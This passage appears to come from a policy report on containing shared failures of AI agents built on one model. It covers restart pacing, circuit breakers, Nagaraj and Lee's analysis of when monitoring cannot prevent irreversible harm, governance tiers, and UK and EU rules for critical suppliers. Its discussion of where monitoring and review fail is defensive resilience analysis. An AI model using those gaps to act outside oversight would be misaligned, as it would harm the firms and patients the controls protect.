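The damage began when the update arrived at nine o'clock, so staff have to review everything the consultants did from then on, even if the alarm went off at eleven. They compare those actions with outside records, such as bank statements and delivery receipts, and separate what they can reverse from what needs compensation. Restarting can cause new errors if a consultant repeats orders that had already gone through. To prevent this, each order can carry a unique number that the payment system accepts only once.

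The consultant should restart on a small share of cases, with staff checking its answers, because the backlog alone can overload it. If 100 claims arrive every hour and the consultant can handle 120, a five-hour stop leaves 500 claims waiting. Clearing them takes 25 hours, because the consultant can handle only 20 extra claims an hour. Raising its capacity to 150 cuts that to ten hours. Organisations that depend on each other also need to agree on the order in which they restart. For example, the hospital group has little reason to resume automatic ordering before the freight company can deliver.

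### Circuit breakers that make things worse

A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops activity that crosses a set limit. A five-second pause helped end the crash of May 2010, but a badly chosen limit can cause the rush it is meant to prevent.

In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a major share index, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on the first trading day of the year and again on the fourth, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the circuit breaker. Many observers blamed the small gap between the two limits. After the pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. Prices might have fallen anyway, so the episode doesn't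 show how large this effect was.

AI agents could make such a rush more sudden. Suppose an agent has to sell some shares this week. Selling now would lose it 1% through a worse price, while being caught in a halt would lose it 8%. Selling now has the lower expected cost once the chance of a halt passes 12.5%. That chance rises as the price nears the limit, and agents that run on the same model may all estimate that it has passed 12.5% at the same moment. Their sales could then push the price to the limit.

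A breaker can also start a second outage. Suppose models A and B can each serve 100 requests a second and normally receive 70. If a breaker cuts off model A and half its traffic moves to model B, model B receives 105 and begins to fail for its own customers. Programs that immediately retry failed requests add still more traffic. They can reduce this load by waiting longer after each failure, by a partly random amount, and model B's supplier can help protect existing customers by reserving capacity for them. UK Finance, the British banking trade association, warns that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

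These problems favour limits that tighten in steps, with a wide gap before a full halt, and that still allow actions that reduce risk, such as cancelling an order. False alarms also reduce the value of a breaker. If a breaker would save €4 million in a failure that happens once in 20 years, it saves an average of €200,000 a year. If each false alarm costs €50,000, more than four a year would outweigh that saving.

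### What monitoring can and cannot prevent

All these steps assume that there is still something left to stop. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring lowers the risk of a shared failure that is irreversible. They consider three kinds of control. Review catches harmful actions, reversal undoes them, and prevention removes an agent's ability to take them or limits their size. For the worst 5% of periods, their formula for the average irreversible harm per agent amounts to:

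share of agents exposed × harm to each × (1 − prevention) × frequency / 0.05

Harm from separate, unshared failures comes on top. The formula applies when the shared failure occurs in no more than 5% of periods.

Suppose 60% of agents run on one model, and in 1% of periods a fault in it does 10 units of irreversible harm through each of them. The average harm per agent over the worst 5% of periods is then 0.6 × 10 × 0.01 / 0.05, or 1.2 units. Better review or reversal doesn't change this, because neither appears in the formula. A cap that removes 90% of the harm lowers the average to 0.12, and halving the share of agents on the model lowers it to 0.6. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, an organisation's choice among circuit breakers and other controls on running agents doesn't change the chance that an irreversible failure eventually happens.

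The conclusion depends on an assumption that they state openly, which is that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Once a reader grants that nobody can catch an action in time or undo it later, it follows almost at once that only making it rarer or smaller will help. The argument is therefore only as strong as the assumption, and the assumption fails in several common situations:

- An action may become final only after a delay. A bank can hold large payments for an hour while a separate check looks at them. If the check catches 80% of the bad ones, the 1.2 units in the example fall to 0.24. The check mustn't run on the faulty model, or it may approve exactly the payments it should catch.
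- Irreversible harm may build up in small steps. Suppose 500 agents each send one wrong payment of €1,000 a minute, and nobody can recover the money. Stopping them after four minutes instead of 20 cuts the loss from €10 million to €2 million. Nagaraj and Lee's assumption itself allows review to catch actions in progress, so their result doesn't cover this case.
- An update may reach agents in stages. If 5% of agents receive it first and their errors show up quickly, monitoring them can protect the other 95%.

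The assumption does apply to an instant payment without a hold, a trade that completes in milliseconds or the publication of patients' records. It may also apply in practice if people have to do the reviewing, since Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every agent's action. But organisations can partly choose how many of their actions fall into this group, because they can delay an irreversible action, cap its size or stop the agent from taking it. Delays could also cause harm, for example if an urgent hospital order is held for an hour.

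### Who can take each step

Reid and colleagues argue that as an organisation's agents deal with outsiders, controlling them increasingly depends on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action beyond the organisation's reach. The table applies their three tiers of governance to the containment steps.

| Step | One firm, for its own agents | A group under common rules | A public authority |
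|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compare its consultants with their normal range | Pool members' alarms | Require reports from several sectors |
| Limit | Cap its own payments and orders | Cap every member's agents in a shared marketplace | Slow or halt a whole market |
| Isolate | Disconnect its agents and refuse outside ones | Suspend a member's agents | Order organisations with no common rules to disconnect |
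| Switch | Use its own spare or its staff | Take over each other's urgent work | Require separate backups and reserved capacity |
| Reconcile | Correct its own records | Use common transaction numbers | Settle who pays when no contract covers the loss |
| Restart | Set its own pace | Agree on an order | Coordinate sectors that need each other |

The last column lists what an authority could do with the right legal powers, which it may not have. In an open environment without such an authority, a firm has only the measures in the first column.

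The supplier of model A doesn't fit into any of these columns, yet it could act fastest, by withdrawing the update for every customer. Withdrawal may not undo the damage. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, that didn't repair the machines the file had already crashed. A customer's contract should therefore specify how quickly the supplier must warn the customer, and whether the customer can return to the old version itself.

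Firms may also spend too little on measures that mostly protect others. Suppose a safeguard costs the bank €60,000 a year and saves it €40,000, but saves other organisations €100,000. The bank has no financial reason to buy it, although the bank and the other organisations together would gain €80,000 after the cost. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyber risk, organisations that decide separately underinvest in prevention, and the shortfall grows with the number of others a failure would reach. Nagaraj and Lee see this as a reason for regulation.

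### Where the rules stand

Finance has the most developed rules for shared suppliers. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year as critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The committee said it was unclear why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers, more than a year after the scheme was set up.

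The Bank replied in April with Breeden's (2026) *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, which quoted both recommendations, rejected the accusation and pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis, its work on adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and its simulations of trading agents. Breeden agreed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure would threaten financial stability. The Treasury told the committee that it intended to designate "only a small number" of suppliers, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

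The designations of the first four firms, all cloud providers, took effect on 13 July. Regulators can now gather information from these firms, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The nine designated firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

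Designation as a critical third party isn't the same as authorisation, and the oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Those firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, and an AI developer could become important to many banks in less time. Regulators are still working out who pays for the oversight, and their consultation runs until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

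The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious incidents and plan how they would leave a critical supplier. EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight. However, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the EU's control over cloud providers could be limited, because many belong to American groups and the list includes only some of their EU subsidiaries.

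Breeden's June speech went further than her April letter by raising the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She didn't set a threshold or say who would operate them. Seers (2026) points out that officials had insisted for years before the speech that existing frameworks were enough.

### Are the existing rules enough?

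The best argument for the existing rules is that most of them apply whatever technology a firm uses. A bank is responsible for a bad loan whether a person or an agent approved it, and a stock exchange can halt trading without knowing who placed the orders. The Treasury can designate an AI developer without a new law. Rules written for today's agents could also become outdated quickly, and in April the Bank found no sign that financial firms were using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. The Bank also cites industry support for its approach, as many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. Their responses are evidence that the rules don't hold firms back, but little evidence of whether the rules would contain a shared failure.

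The objection to making each firm responsible for its own agents is that this leaves out failures that arise between firms. Each bank may test its own agent properly and still not know that its competitors' agents would sell at the same moment. Designation helps with a shared supplier, but not with agents from different suppliers that react alike. It is also less clear how far resilience oversight covers a model that stays online but gives wrong answers. Breeden herself acknowledged in June that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

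The existing rules look reasonably well suited to a cloud outage that stops several banks, but much less suited to a fault that crosses sectors. On the Monday of the bad update, UK financial regulators could demand answers from the bank and the insurer, and from the supplier of model A if the Treasury had designated it. Their powers over financial firms wouldn't extend to the freight company or the hospital group, where the missing medicines could do the most harm.
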